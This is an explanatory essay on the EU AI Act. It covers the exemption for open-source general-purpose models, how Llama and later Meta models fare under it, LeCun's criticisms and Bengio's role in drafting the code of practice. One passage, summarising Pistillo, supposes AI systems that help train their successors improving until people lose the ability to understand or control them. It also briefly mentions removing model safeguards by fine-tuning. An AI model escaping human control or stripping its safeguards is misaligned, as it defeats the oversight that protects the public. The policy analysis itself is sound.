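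In July 2023, after Parliament had voted, EleutherAI published a more detailed paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, with GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION. EleutherAI was a volunteer group that had grown into a research laboratory. The paper explained why a volunteer project couldn't fulfil some of the duties Parliament wanted to impose on providers of foundation models. A quality management system needs a definite product and staff who know the law. Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure its energy use, and open projects usually train on somebody else's cluster. Parliament also wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years after release. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have had to keep the files.

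The six groups proposed baseline requirements for every foundation model on the market, including open ones, covering transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models in commercial use or above some threshold. In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso wrote that key elements of this approach had reached the Spanish presidency's compromise by mid-November. Other people were also proposing tiers that autumn, so it is hard to say how much the groups' proposal influenced the compromise.

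Most of the groups' other requests reached the law at least in part. They had supported an AI Office, and the Act created one. They had wanted a research exemption that allowed limited real-world testing, such as public demos. The 2024 text included a research exemption but did not extend it to real-world testing. They had also asked lawmakers to make clear that sharing AI components in a public repository creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page states that people who share tools and components under an open licence should not have to meet supply-chain duties, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

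Open developers got more on documentation than the joint paper had requested. The paper's baseline would have required every provider to document its model, and Keller and Warso repeated that demand on 28 November, arguing that even well-funded companies avoid the cost of transparency unless the law compels them. Eight days later, the negotiators' compromise text contained an exemption for open models. GitHub had been lobbying for broader relief than the joint paper requested. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, its chief executive had told policymakers in Brussels that the Act should exempt developers. The open-source consultancy inno3 thinks lawmakers designed the relief for models hastily, borrowing software-licence concepts that do not fit AI very well (*Open Source and AI*).

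### What an exempt provider may skip

Article 53(2) contains the exemption, and Article 54(6) extends it to the duty to appoint an EU representative (text in *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The table shows which duties apply to the provider of an open model. Its first five rows agree with the comparison in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May.

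| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based outside the EU, Article 54 | No | Yes |
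| Cooperation with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and security duties, Article 55 | No (the same as for closed models) | Yes |

Lawmakers created the exemption because they considered that an open release already supplies the information. *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, on ai-act-law.eu, treats an openly licensed model as highly transparent if the provider publishes its parameters and describes its architecture and use.

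The exemption makes sense for the documents owed to downstream developers, who can read the public description and test the model themselves. It is less convincing for the technical documentation owed to the AI Office. Nobody can recover test results or energy use from the weights, so the exemption saves the provider work but leaves the authorities without that information.

The same reasoning explains why two duties remain. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page says that releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or show that the developer respected copyright. A novelist, for example, cannot tell from a model's published weights whether the company trained it on her books.

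In the same recital, the lawmakers say that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk, but they don't explain why. One reason may be that the exempted duties make up for missing information, while the rules for systemic risk address what a model can do. Publishing a dangerous capability gives more people access to it without making it less dangerous. In its FAQ, the European Commission accordingly tells open developers of models with systemic risk to notify it and take safety measures, just as closed developers must.

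The exemption can also end after release, because the Commission can move a model into the upper tier even if it is below the threshold. The provider would then have safety duties for a model that people around the world had already copied.

Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for open-source AI *systems*, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. It takes these systems out of the Act altogether unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or have transparency duties, as chatbots do. inno3 points out that the remaining systems had no duties under the Act anyway. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), another law firm's guide, similarly finds that the exemption for systems has little practical effect, and describes the one for models as broader "but still limited".

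### Which licences and business models qualify

The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that a licence must let anyone obtain the model without paying and let users run, alter and redistribute it. The provider may verify users for security reasons if it doesn't unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. It may also ask for credit and require people who redistribute the model to use the same or comparable terms.

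The Commission also lists restrictions that would disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on redistributing the model or parts of it;
- a need for extra permission once a service has more than a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

The Commission's guidelines let a provider forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, where the Commission wants a licence to allow use without any restrictions beyond credit and sharing terms. The guidelines probably allow a licence to ban a short list of dangerous uses but not a long list of unwelcome ones.

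To qualify for the exemption, a provider must also publish the model's parameters and describe its architecture, the kinds of input and output it handles, what it can and can't do, and what a developer needs to build it into a product. The provider doesn't have to publish the training data or the training code.

The last condition is that the provider does not monetise the model. *Recital 103*, on the European Commission's website, denies the exemption to components that earn money through technical support or other related services, or through users' personal data. It does not treat putting a component in an open repository as monetisation in itself.

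The guidelines are less strict. The Commission objects to paid support only when users can't do without it, and it allows a company to give one version away and sell a premium one with advanced features. But a provider loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model free and charges businesses, or if it offers the model only on its own platform and users have to pay or see advertisements there. inno3 expects the boundary to stay unclear until the AI Office has decided some cases, particularly for companies that sell access to their own open models.

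### Why Llama's licence fails the test

Anyone who accepts the license can download most of Meta's Llama models, adapt them and build a business on them. But the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a company to get separate permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason, if its services had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* contains the same clause.

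Very few companies have more than 700 million monthly active users. The clause counts users only in the month before release, so a start-up that passes that number in 2027 can keep using Llama 4. The clause mostly keeps Meta's biggest rivals from using its work for free. But it almost exactly matches the Commission's example of a disqualifying restriction, which is extra licensing above a certain number of monthly active users. The guidelines make no exception for clauses that affect only a few firms.

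Meta could argue that its licence lets practically everyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, as Article 53(2) requires. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court might accept the argument.

That argument is much harder to make for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence's rights to such models from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. They may only use finished products that contain the models. It would be odd for EU law to treat a model as open when people and companies based in the EU have no right to download it.

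In practice the clause favours foreign companies. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page, an American firm may build a product on a multimodal Llama model and sell it in the EU, even if developers in its European office do the work, but a company based in Berlin may not do the same. Someone who lives in the EU and works for a foreign firm may use the model for that job but not for a private project.

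The reports disagree about why Meta did this. In 2024, a spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, citing the news site Axios, attributes the decision to privacy law, which European regulators had suggested Meta might be breaking by training on Facebook and Instagram data. For Llama 4, The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reported that Meta cited uncertainty about the AI Act. The clause is therefore weak evidence that the Act alone kept these models from European developers, since Meta had at least one other legal reason to withhold them.

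Meta's use policy for Llama forbids help with weapons and terrorism, which easily fits the Commission's allowance for safety terms. It also forbids spam, all military uses, and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's FAQ page gives the example of an electricity company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid even with government certification. This ban is difficult to call proportionate because it treats a certified grid operator the same as a careless amateur, though the Commission might still accept it for something as sensitive as electricity.

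Meta doesn't really claim otherwise. Asked on the same page whether Llama is open source, it answers that the models have "a bespoke commercial license". The Open Source Initiative forum thread *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* is angrier and accuses Meta of "open washing", or claiming the prestige of open source without granting its freedoms.

Failing the test makes fairly little difference to Meta. For a Llama model below the threshold, it would have to write the two sets of documents and appoint a representative, a role its existing Irish company could presumably fill. For a model above the threshold, such as the largest Llama 3.1, the licence doesn't change the duties. Meta also has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 4, because it released the model in April 2025, before the duties began to apply.

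### A model that probably qualifies

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters that people can run on their own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including in closed products, as long as they keep the notices and mark their changes. MIT, another common licence, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Neither sets a user limit, forbids particular uses or excludes Europeans. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called the new licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

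The model is probably below the compute threshold as well. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, a 30-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁵ operations only after about 56 trillion training tokens, more than three times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The estimate leaves out any compute spent on the larger model, but the margin is wide. If Meta has published the required information and doesn't charge for the model, it can skip the technical documentation. The copyright policy and the training summary were due on the day of release, because the duties had begun to apply a year earlier.

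Whether an open-weight model is exempt depends on its licence and its training compute. That applies to Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and multi-step tasks whose weights Meta released in October 2026, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Kitson adds that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary. As long as Meta keeps its best models closed, the exemption's exclusion of models with systemic risk will affect it less than it would have when it released Llama 3.1, which was far above the threshold.

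### Is the exemption too narrow?

Open developers can complain that the law exempts them from documentation, which is the easy part, but leaves them with the harder work on copyright. Good open projects document their models anyway, as EleutherAI and its partners said in 2023, because people can't contribute to a project that hasn't been explained. To fill in the AI Office's template for the training summary, a developer has to describe its data sources, how it collected the data, and the main websites it scraped. It also has to respect a growing number of opt-outs, which inno3 fears will shrink the pool of free data and make it harder to build competitive models in Europe.

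Disclosure may soon carry more legal risk. According to inno3, the European Parliament recommended in March 2026 that the law presume a company trained on a protected work unless the company has been fully transparent about its data. In April, the French Senate adopted a bill with a similar aim. Volunteer groups, unlike large companies, can't pay lawyers to contest such a presumption.

But releasing a model openly is no reason to care less about authors. And the most open developers won't necessarily find the summary hardest to write. EleutherAI had already published and documented the Pile, its 800-gigabyte training dataset, so it had most of the information a summary needs. A company that releases its weights but keeps its data secret has much more to lose from having to publish a summary.

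Many small projects won't need the exemption, because the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. GPT-NeoX, a language model from EleutherAI with 20 billion parameters, would have had to train on about 830 billion tokens to reach that threshold. At roughly four characters per token, that is about four passes through the Pile.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns research. The six groups described open models like EleutherAI's as research artefacts, meant for use only after somebody has adapted them. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide on Hugging Face, notes that the law exempts research models as well as open ones. But a university group that uploads a large model so that others can check its results has put it on the market, and may have the same copyright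 duties as a company. Those duties are manageable, but lawmakers had less reason to burden such groups than anyone else.

### Does it leave capable models under-regulated?

One can also object that the rules require too little. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and it turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. The law didn't require anyone to test for that before release, and the AI Office has no evaluation results to ask for. A user can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, far too little to become a provider under the Commission's fine-tuning rule.

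Most of this would be true without the exemption. A closed model trained with the same compute has no safety duties either, although its developer can withdraw it or block a user. If Parliament and the Council deleted Article 53(2), an open model's developer would have to produce more documents but still wouldn't have to test the model for hacking ability. Anyone who wants such models tested before release should press for a lower threshold or for a criterion other than compute.

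The exemption deprives the authorities of information, as Open Future worried it would in November 2023. The Commission needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to move it into the upper tier, but it gave up routine records on open models just below the threshold. It can still download and test these models itself, and it has powers to request information and evaluate models. But someone at the AI Office must first suspect that a particular model needs checking, and by then the model is already available for anyone to download.

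Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption ends "exactly where frontier models start". That was roughly true when negotiators chose the compute threshold in 2023, but an open developer now loses the exemption well before reaching the frontier. Better training methods also get more out of the same compute, so models under the threshold become more capable each year. Meta, for example, advertises its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer as able to write and debug code and complete multi-step requests. Raising the threshold would help open developers who are no longer near the frontier, but it would also mean that developers of more capable downloadable models had no duty to test them.

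## Do LeCun's criticisms of European AI regulation hold up?

LeCun kept objecting after the AI Act became law, even though it exempts research models and gives some open models lighter duties. From 2024 on, he argued that the law regulates research, that safety rules favour large companies with closed models, and that countries need open models to keep their independence and their cultures. He named the Act only when making the first criticism. He directed the others mostly at American companies and policy, so they count against European law only where a European rule does what he describes.

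### Does the Act regulate research?

LeCun made this complaint in May 2024 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, the week the Council gave the Act its final approval. He was still Meta's chief AI scientist. According to CNN's *Big Tech execs say Europe’s new AI law could harm innovation*, he said that "clauses in the EU AI act and various other places" regulated research and development, and added, "I don't think it's a good idea." He did not name a specific clause in the remarks CNN quoted.

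Two exclusions in the Act seem to contradict LeCun. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built "specifically" for scientific research and development and used for that "sole purpose". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, including research aimed at a product, according to Recital 25 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A doctoral student who trains a language model to see how it fails has no duties under the Act, and neither does a company that tries out a new design and discards it.

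But some duties on model providers begin before release. In a question-and-answer document from spring 2025, the European Commission quotes Article 2(8) and then lists them. A company must notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross the compute threshold, document training and testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from development itself. The AI Office expects to start talking to developers of the largest models early in development.

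The duty to document is easy to reconcile with Article 2(8), because a company that wants to sell a model has to describe how it trained it, and can't do so without records. The duty to notify is harder to reconcile because it can fall due before training has finished and months before any release. A company that later scraps the model will still have reported a development project to a regulator. LeCun is right that this is regulation of development, and the boundary is unclear enough that people have asked the European Commission for more detailed guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice.

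The regulation is still fairly light and covers very few projects. Nobody needs the Commission's permission to train a model. The Commission estimated in 2025 that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and that only "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk. LeCun's claim is true of those companies' largest projects but of almost no other AI research.

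### Models that companies use only internally

The Act does not apply to a laboratory that only studies the models it trains, but it may apply to one that uses an unreleased model in its own work. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers a good deal of such use. Pistillo notes that internal use can last a long time, as OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

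His argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying them for its "own use in the Union". To use a model for much, a company has to build it into a system with access to tools, code and computers. Recital 97 says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The provider would then have duties before any customer had seen the model.

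The recital makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's summary of it doesn't extend the exception to models with systemic risk, which matter most here.

Pistillo also doesn't think the exclusion for scientific research would cover many companies. He reads "specifically" and "sole" to mean that a company must have built the model only for scientific research. A general-purpose model that helps engineers design its successor, and that the company also plans to sell, would fail that test. Work before the internal launch would arguably stay outside the Act under Article 2(8). Pistillo's memorandum is a preprint that has not yet been reviewed, and he describes the whole question as open.

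If he is right, LeCun's complaint is stronger than the two exclusions suggest, because the Act would cover some of the tools that the leading laboratories use for research. But Bengio's concerns are a reason to regulate this internal use. Pistillo cites the fear that AI systems which help to train their successors could improve so fast that people lose the ability to understand or control them.

LeCun doesn't take it seriously, at least for now. At VivaTech he also used his jet airliner comparison, telling CNN that trying to make superintelligent AI safe today was like asking about jet safety in 1925. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules for machines that nobody has built. It fits Article 55 less well, because that article makes a company evaluate a model it has already trained, while an engineer in 1925 had no jet to test. The comparison still has some force where evaluators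 look for early signs of loss of control, since they have to guess which present behaviour would matter in a much more capable system.

### Who bears the cost of safety rules?

LeCun warned in 2023 that regulating AI research could lead to "regulatory capture", in which companies get the rules that suit them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He was blunter at VivaTech in June 2026, after leaving Meta and founding the French start-up AMI Labs. He said companies like Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

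EU law does not do that. Below the compute threshold, it places fewer duties on providers of open models than on providers of closed ones. LeCun was talking about what some American companies want, and even if he is right about them, that is little evidence of what Parliament and the Council adopted.

The economic argument behind the accusation, that compliance burdens small developers more than large ones, deserves more attention. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs evaluators, lawyers and security staff however many customers it has. Suppose that testing a model properly costs 3 million euros. This would add 10% to the cost of a 30 million euro training run, but only 0.1% to the cost of a 3 billion euro one.

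The threshold limits this effect considerably, as Bengio and his allies argued in 2023. A start-up below it can compete with Google or OpenAI without paying for the safety work they have to do, which is, if anything, an advantage for the start-up. The rules are hardest on developers just above the threshold, which take on the full set of safety duties with much less revenue than Google or OpenAI to pay for them.

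The rules give small companies some relief, but not where costs are likely to be highest. The European Commission says that the code of practice should let small and medium-sized providers comply with the ordinary duties in simplified ways. For models that pose systemic risk, the Commission mentions only that reporting should reflect a provider's size. A small company with a very capable model still has to test it. The Commission can also change which models count as posing systemic risk, a power the Centre for European Reform criticised for leaving companies uncertain. Large companies can more easily pay people to follow such changes.

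Public lobbying by big companies is weak evidence for or against LeCun's theory that the rules benefit them. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told CNN at the same fair in 2024 that he welcomed regulation but that "not just the largest company but every company in Europe" had to be able to implement it. He was making the argument for small companies, though one might expect an executive of one of the world's largest to like the rules if LeCun were right. This doesn't disprove the theory, because a company can dislike a rule and still gain if it hurts rivals more.

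LeCun has a better case on open models above the threshold. An open developer can't recall its model or block a user, and the European Commission acknowledges that the duties in Article 55 may be harder to carry out once the weights are public. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards removed already circulate. An open developer may therefore have to do more before release than a closed one to meet the same duties. If a capability is dangerous enough, it might conclude that it can't release the weights at all. So above the threshold, the law favours closed models in practice, even though its text treats both alike.

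Whether this is unfair depends on how large the dangers are. LeCun thinks people greatly exaggerate them. French Tech Journal reports that he compared them to the spam and scams that came with email, which people then dealt with. But spam filters improved because they could fail millions of times without much harm, and we can't safely learn about biological weapons that way. The comparison is more persuasive for fraud and routine cybercrime, where defenders get the same tools as attackers and plenty of practice.

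### Which European rule stands in the way of open models?

LeCun's case for open models has become more political over time. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong language model that anyone could download, and many people concluded that China was overtaking the United States. LeCun, then still at Meta, replied that the correct conclusion was that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", according to OODA Loop's *China’s love of open-source AI may shut down fast*. His remark was about the technology race and did not concern European law.

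By June 2026 LeCun was talking about sovereignty. A few days before VivaTech, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Maddyness quotes him as saying that governments "want to ensure their sovereignty in AI, and I believe they are right". He expects AI assistants to supply nearly all the information people consume, and he wants many different assistants for the same reason that countries want many newspapers. The suspension is good evidence for his argument about dependence, because an American order can cut Europeans off from a service that runs on American computers but can't delete a model they have already downloaded.

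LeCun made the same argument at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026. In the transcript published in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he compares limiting access to AI for security reasons with restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and calls it "akin to medieval obscurantism". He mentions no EU rule. The obstacles he names are that most countries lack the money or talent to build their own large models, that many partners have to work together, and that governments have to support the effort.

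His own plan is Project Tapestry, which he launched in April 2026 with the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI. Each participant would digitise its own cultural material and train the model on it locally. Participants would keep their data and exchange only the model's parameters, which would gradually combine into one shared model. Anyone could then fine-tune that model for a particular language, culture or set of political views.

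The AI Act doesn't forbid this and makes the last step fairly easy. Under the Commission's guidelines, a public broadcaster that adapted the shared model to Estonian would have a provider's duties only if the adaptation took more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Training the shared model would be harder. LeCun wants it to beat the best proprietary systems, which would almost certainly take it past the compute threshold. Its provider would then have the full safety duties, however open the model's licence was. The partners would have to establish who the provider was, and that provider would also have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, relying on what each participant disclosed. These requirements would complicate the project for a loose confederation of volunteers, governments and companies, but they would not ban it.

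Repealing the chapter on models wouldn't give Europe a leading open model either. The Centre for Future Generations observes that Chinese models dominate the open-weight field and that Mistral releases open models but doesn't compete at the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends much more investment, along with infrastructure that would make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud providers and chips. It also recommends clearer rules, particularly for AI with both civilian and military uses. Regulation is one of the things to fix, along with money and computing power, which LeCun himself mentions.

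### What kept Meta's AI out of Europe?

European rules did delay some of Meta's products while LeCun worked there. The clearest case involves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In June 2024 Meta stopped training its models on its EU and UK users' public posts after privacy activists complained to regulators under the GDPR. Ireland's data protection authority had asked it to stop, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. Meyer (2024) explains in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* that the activists argued Meta lacked a secure legal basis for this training and could not repurpose what people had posted on Facebook and Instagram years before.

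The UK has kept an almost identical copy of the GDPR, but the AI Act doesn't apply there. Meta paused its plans in both the UK and the EU, so the AI Act can't have been the reason. Meta resumed its British plans that September after promising to make it easier for users to opt out.

After the GDPR complaints stopped the training, Meta chose to hold back its AI assistant as well. It thought an assistant trained without European data would understand too little of Europe's languages and culture to be worth launching. X had also stopped training on Europeans' personal data, and LinkedIn never started, but both kept offering AI features in Europe.

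Meta's decision in the same year to withhold its multimodal Llama models is harder to explain, because the company blamed European regulation in general terms while press reports cited privacy law. The AI Act is an unlikely cause, since Meta would have had until August 2027 to bring models released in 2024 into compliance.

Meta's choice of which models to withhold also suggests that the Act was not the reason, since the Act sets the same duties for models that handle images as for text-only models. If those duties had worried Meta, it would have had most reason to withhold the largest Llama 3.1, a text model far above the compute threshold, but it put that model on the European market. Images raise different questions under privacy law, because people's photographs are personal data.

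Meta had more reason to mention the AI Act when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, because the code of practice was still in draft and the Commission had not yet explained which licences it would accept as open. But the 2027 deadline applied to Llama 4 too, so a company that wanted European users could have released the model before these questions were settled.

### The letter of September 2024

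LeCun signed the open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, published on 19 September 2024, as "VP & Chief AI Scientist, Meta". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also signed, as did the heads of Spotify, SAP and Ericsson. Bicheno (2024) reports in *Meta, Ericsson, and many others sign open letter to EU over AI* that Meta coordinated the letter and that it ran as an advertisement in the *Financial Times*. LeCun's signature is therefore better evidence of Meta's position than the remarks he made in his own name.

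The letter's signatories warned that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal models. They blamed "fragmented and unpredictable" decisions and the "huge uncertainty" that data protection authorities had created about which data companies could use for training. They asked for quick and consistent decisions under EU data rules. The letter never mentions the AI Act, so citing it as a protest against the Act's duties on model providers is a mistake.

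The complaint about inconsistent regulators had some merit. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the GDPR is unclear about collecting data from the web, and that authorities in different countries had reached slightly different conclusions. Even Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose organisation had filed the complaints against Meta, told Meyer that the company was "absolutely right" about the conflicting views. He also thought that some of the authorities' guidance showed a poor understanding of how language models work. But regulators can be consistent without allowing what Meta wanted to do, and Schrems's organisation would presumably be happy if they all quickly refused it.

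### What changed after LeCun left Meta?

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He hasn't cited European regulation as a reason. French Tech Journal reports that Meta's research laboratory had been drawn into short-term work on its language models, and that there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. LeCun evidently wasn't just repeating Meta's position when he supported open models. He had been among the executives who argued inside the company for releasing Llama 2 openly, and he told the UN audience that he had tried and failed to persuade Meta's leadership to back an international open model.

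His targets moved after he left:

| Date and occasion | His post | What he criticised | EU law named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, VivaTech | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Regulation of research and development | AI Act |
| September 2024, open letter | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Inconsistent decisions on training data | GDPR |
| Early 2025, comment on DeepSeek | Chief AI scientist, Meta | The view that China was overtaking the US | None |
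| June 2026, VivaTech | Founder, AMI Labs | The American suspension and Anthropic | None |
| 2026, UN Open Source Week | Founder, AMI Labs | Calls to restrict access to AI | None |

In the UN speech and the press reports from VivaTech, LeCun neither repeats nor withdraws his objection to the AI Act. He said in June 2026 that AI tools involve risks and that "those risks must be mitigated", which is consistent with his view in 2023, when he already accepted that governments should regulate products. TechCentral.ie quotes a summary of his view that would have fitted either year: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." There is little sign that he has changed his position, although he has changed his emphasis.

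His commercial interests have changed more. AMI Labs has raised a billion euros to build world models, which learn from video, sound and sensor data as well as text, and predict the results of actions. According to TechCentral.ie, its system works with abstract representations and doesn't generate content. The Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models covers only those that generate content, so a pure world model might not meet it even with a very large training run. The legal definition could still cover a world model if it proved general enough. Until AMI Labs puts a model on the market or into service, Article 2(8) exempts most of its research from the AI Act.

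## What was Bengio's part in drafting the code of practice?

Bengio spent about nine months helping to draft the code of practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. He chaired Working Group 3, one of the four drafting groups, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. The group covered technical risk mitigation, meaning the safeguards a developer builds into or around a model and the security that stops people stealing it. Bengio did not lead the drafting as a whole, and other groups wrote two of the code's most disputed parts, the list of systemic risks and the provisions on outside evaluation.

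### Why the Act left the detail to a code

CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, notes that the Act does not make clear how a developer should assess and mitigate systemic risks in practice. Harmonised standards would normally provide this detail, but none existed for general-purpose models in 2024, and the duties were due to apply from August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until the standards are ready.

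In Article 56, Parliament and the Council therefore told the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code, with a deadline of 2 May 2025. The code had to identify the types of systemic risk and set out the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them (quoted in MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*). This left a lot for the code to settle. Experts can revise a code as the technology changes without reopening the Act, but the drawback is that unelected people made choices that the legislators had avoided.

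In 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were proposing a voluntary code instead of legal duties, Bengio and his allies argued that such a code would be inadequate. The code he later helped draft is consistent with that objection, because it explains how to meet legal duties that bind a company whether or not it signs.

### How the drafting worked

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to model developers, firms that build on their models, campaign groups, rightsholders, academics and other independent experts. Those who qualified joined a plenary, which met only online and divided into the four working groups. They could join as many groups as they liked and comment on each draft at a meeting or in writing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports more than 1,000 contributors.

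The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code because a thousand people couldn't write it together. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the 30 September 2024 notice that introduced the chairs.

| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Assessment of systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
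| 3 | Technical mitigation of systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Governance of systemic risk within companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

The nine people in the last three rows wrote the safety and security chapter. The AI Office had also planned to have one chair coordinate the whole text, but the drafts list nobody in that role.

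The chairs worked fast. Their first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The chairs then had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions before the second draft, which the European Commission (2025) dates to 19 December. They warned readers that an unchanged passage wasn't necessarily settled, because they might not have got to it yet. The next comment period ran over Christmas to 15 January and brought in 336 submissions. A third draft followed in March. The final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months late according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* (2025), and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

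Officially, the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what participants submitted. In practice this gave them power, because participants often wanted opposite things and the chairs had to choose.

But Bengio and his colleagues worked within limits that the Commission set. The AI Office picked the chairs, decided who was eligible to take part, gave legal advice, and supplied the proposal from which Working Group 2 was to develop its list of risks. It also kept responsibility for the template for the public summary of training data. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, were to judge whether the finished code was adequate, and they accepted it. If they had rejected it, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Bengio and his colleagues also had no say over who signed, since each company decided that for itself.

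### What changed in Bengio's own part

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs wanted each developer to write a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it manages systemic risk, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The chairs did not specify how much protection was enough, and asked participants which security standards should apply.

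The chairs answered the question five weeks later. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would require developers to be able to stop "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including their own staff, from stealing the weights. This corresponds to SL3, the third level of a security scale from the American research organisation RAND. The chairs also added a long list of measures, such as encrypting stored weights and background checks on employees with access to them. They explained that respondents had asked for something more concrete, and said they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

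The chairs encouraged, but did not require, stronger protection by developers that expect a foreign state to try to steal their models. This is a sizeable gap, because the models that would do the most harm in the wrong hands are presumably the ones states most want. But many developers might not have been able to meet a higher requirement, and a voluntary code that nobody could follow would not have protected any models.

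The chairs were less prescriptive about safeguards against misuse. Some respondents wanted to know exactly which ones the code required. The chairs replied that few solutions were known to work, and that a fixed list might go out of date or even become "actively counterproductive". They listed six kinds for developers to consider, including filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users. Developers could choose among these or find others, as long as the result was proportionate to the risk. This left engineers much room to work out safety as they build, as LeCun expects them to, but they had to show that their safeguards worked.

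Working Group 3 also dealt with whether a developer should go ahead with a model. Both drafts required developers to set out in advance the conditions under which they would stop. Under the first draft, one of the ways a developer could resume was by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. In the second, the chairs removed that option from the provision and required the developer to put mitigations in place and then show that the risk was acceptable.

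Another change favoured developers. The first draft had developers state when their decisions would "have input or require authorisation" from outsiders, including governments. Some readers evidently took this as a step towards licensing. In the second draft, the chairs clarified that developers don't have to involve outsiders in these decisions and only have to disclose whether they do. The final text keeps that version.

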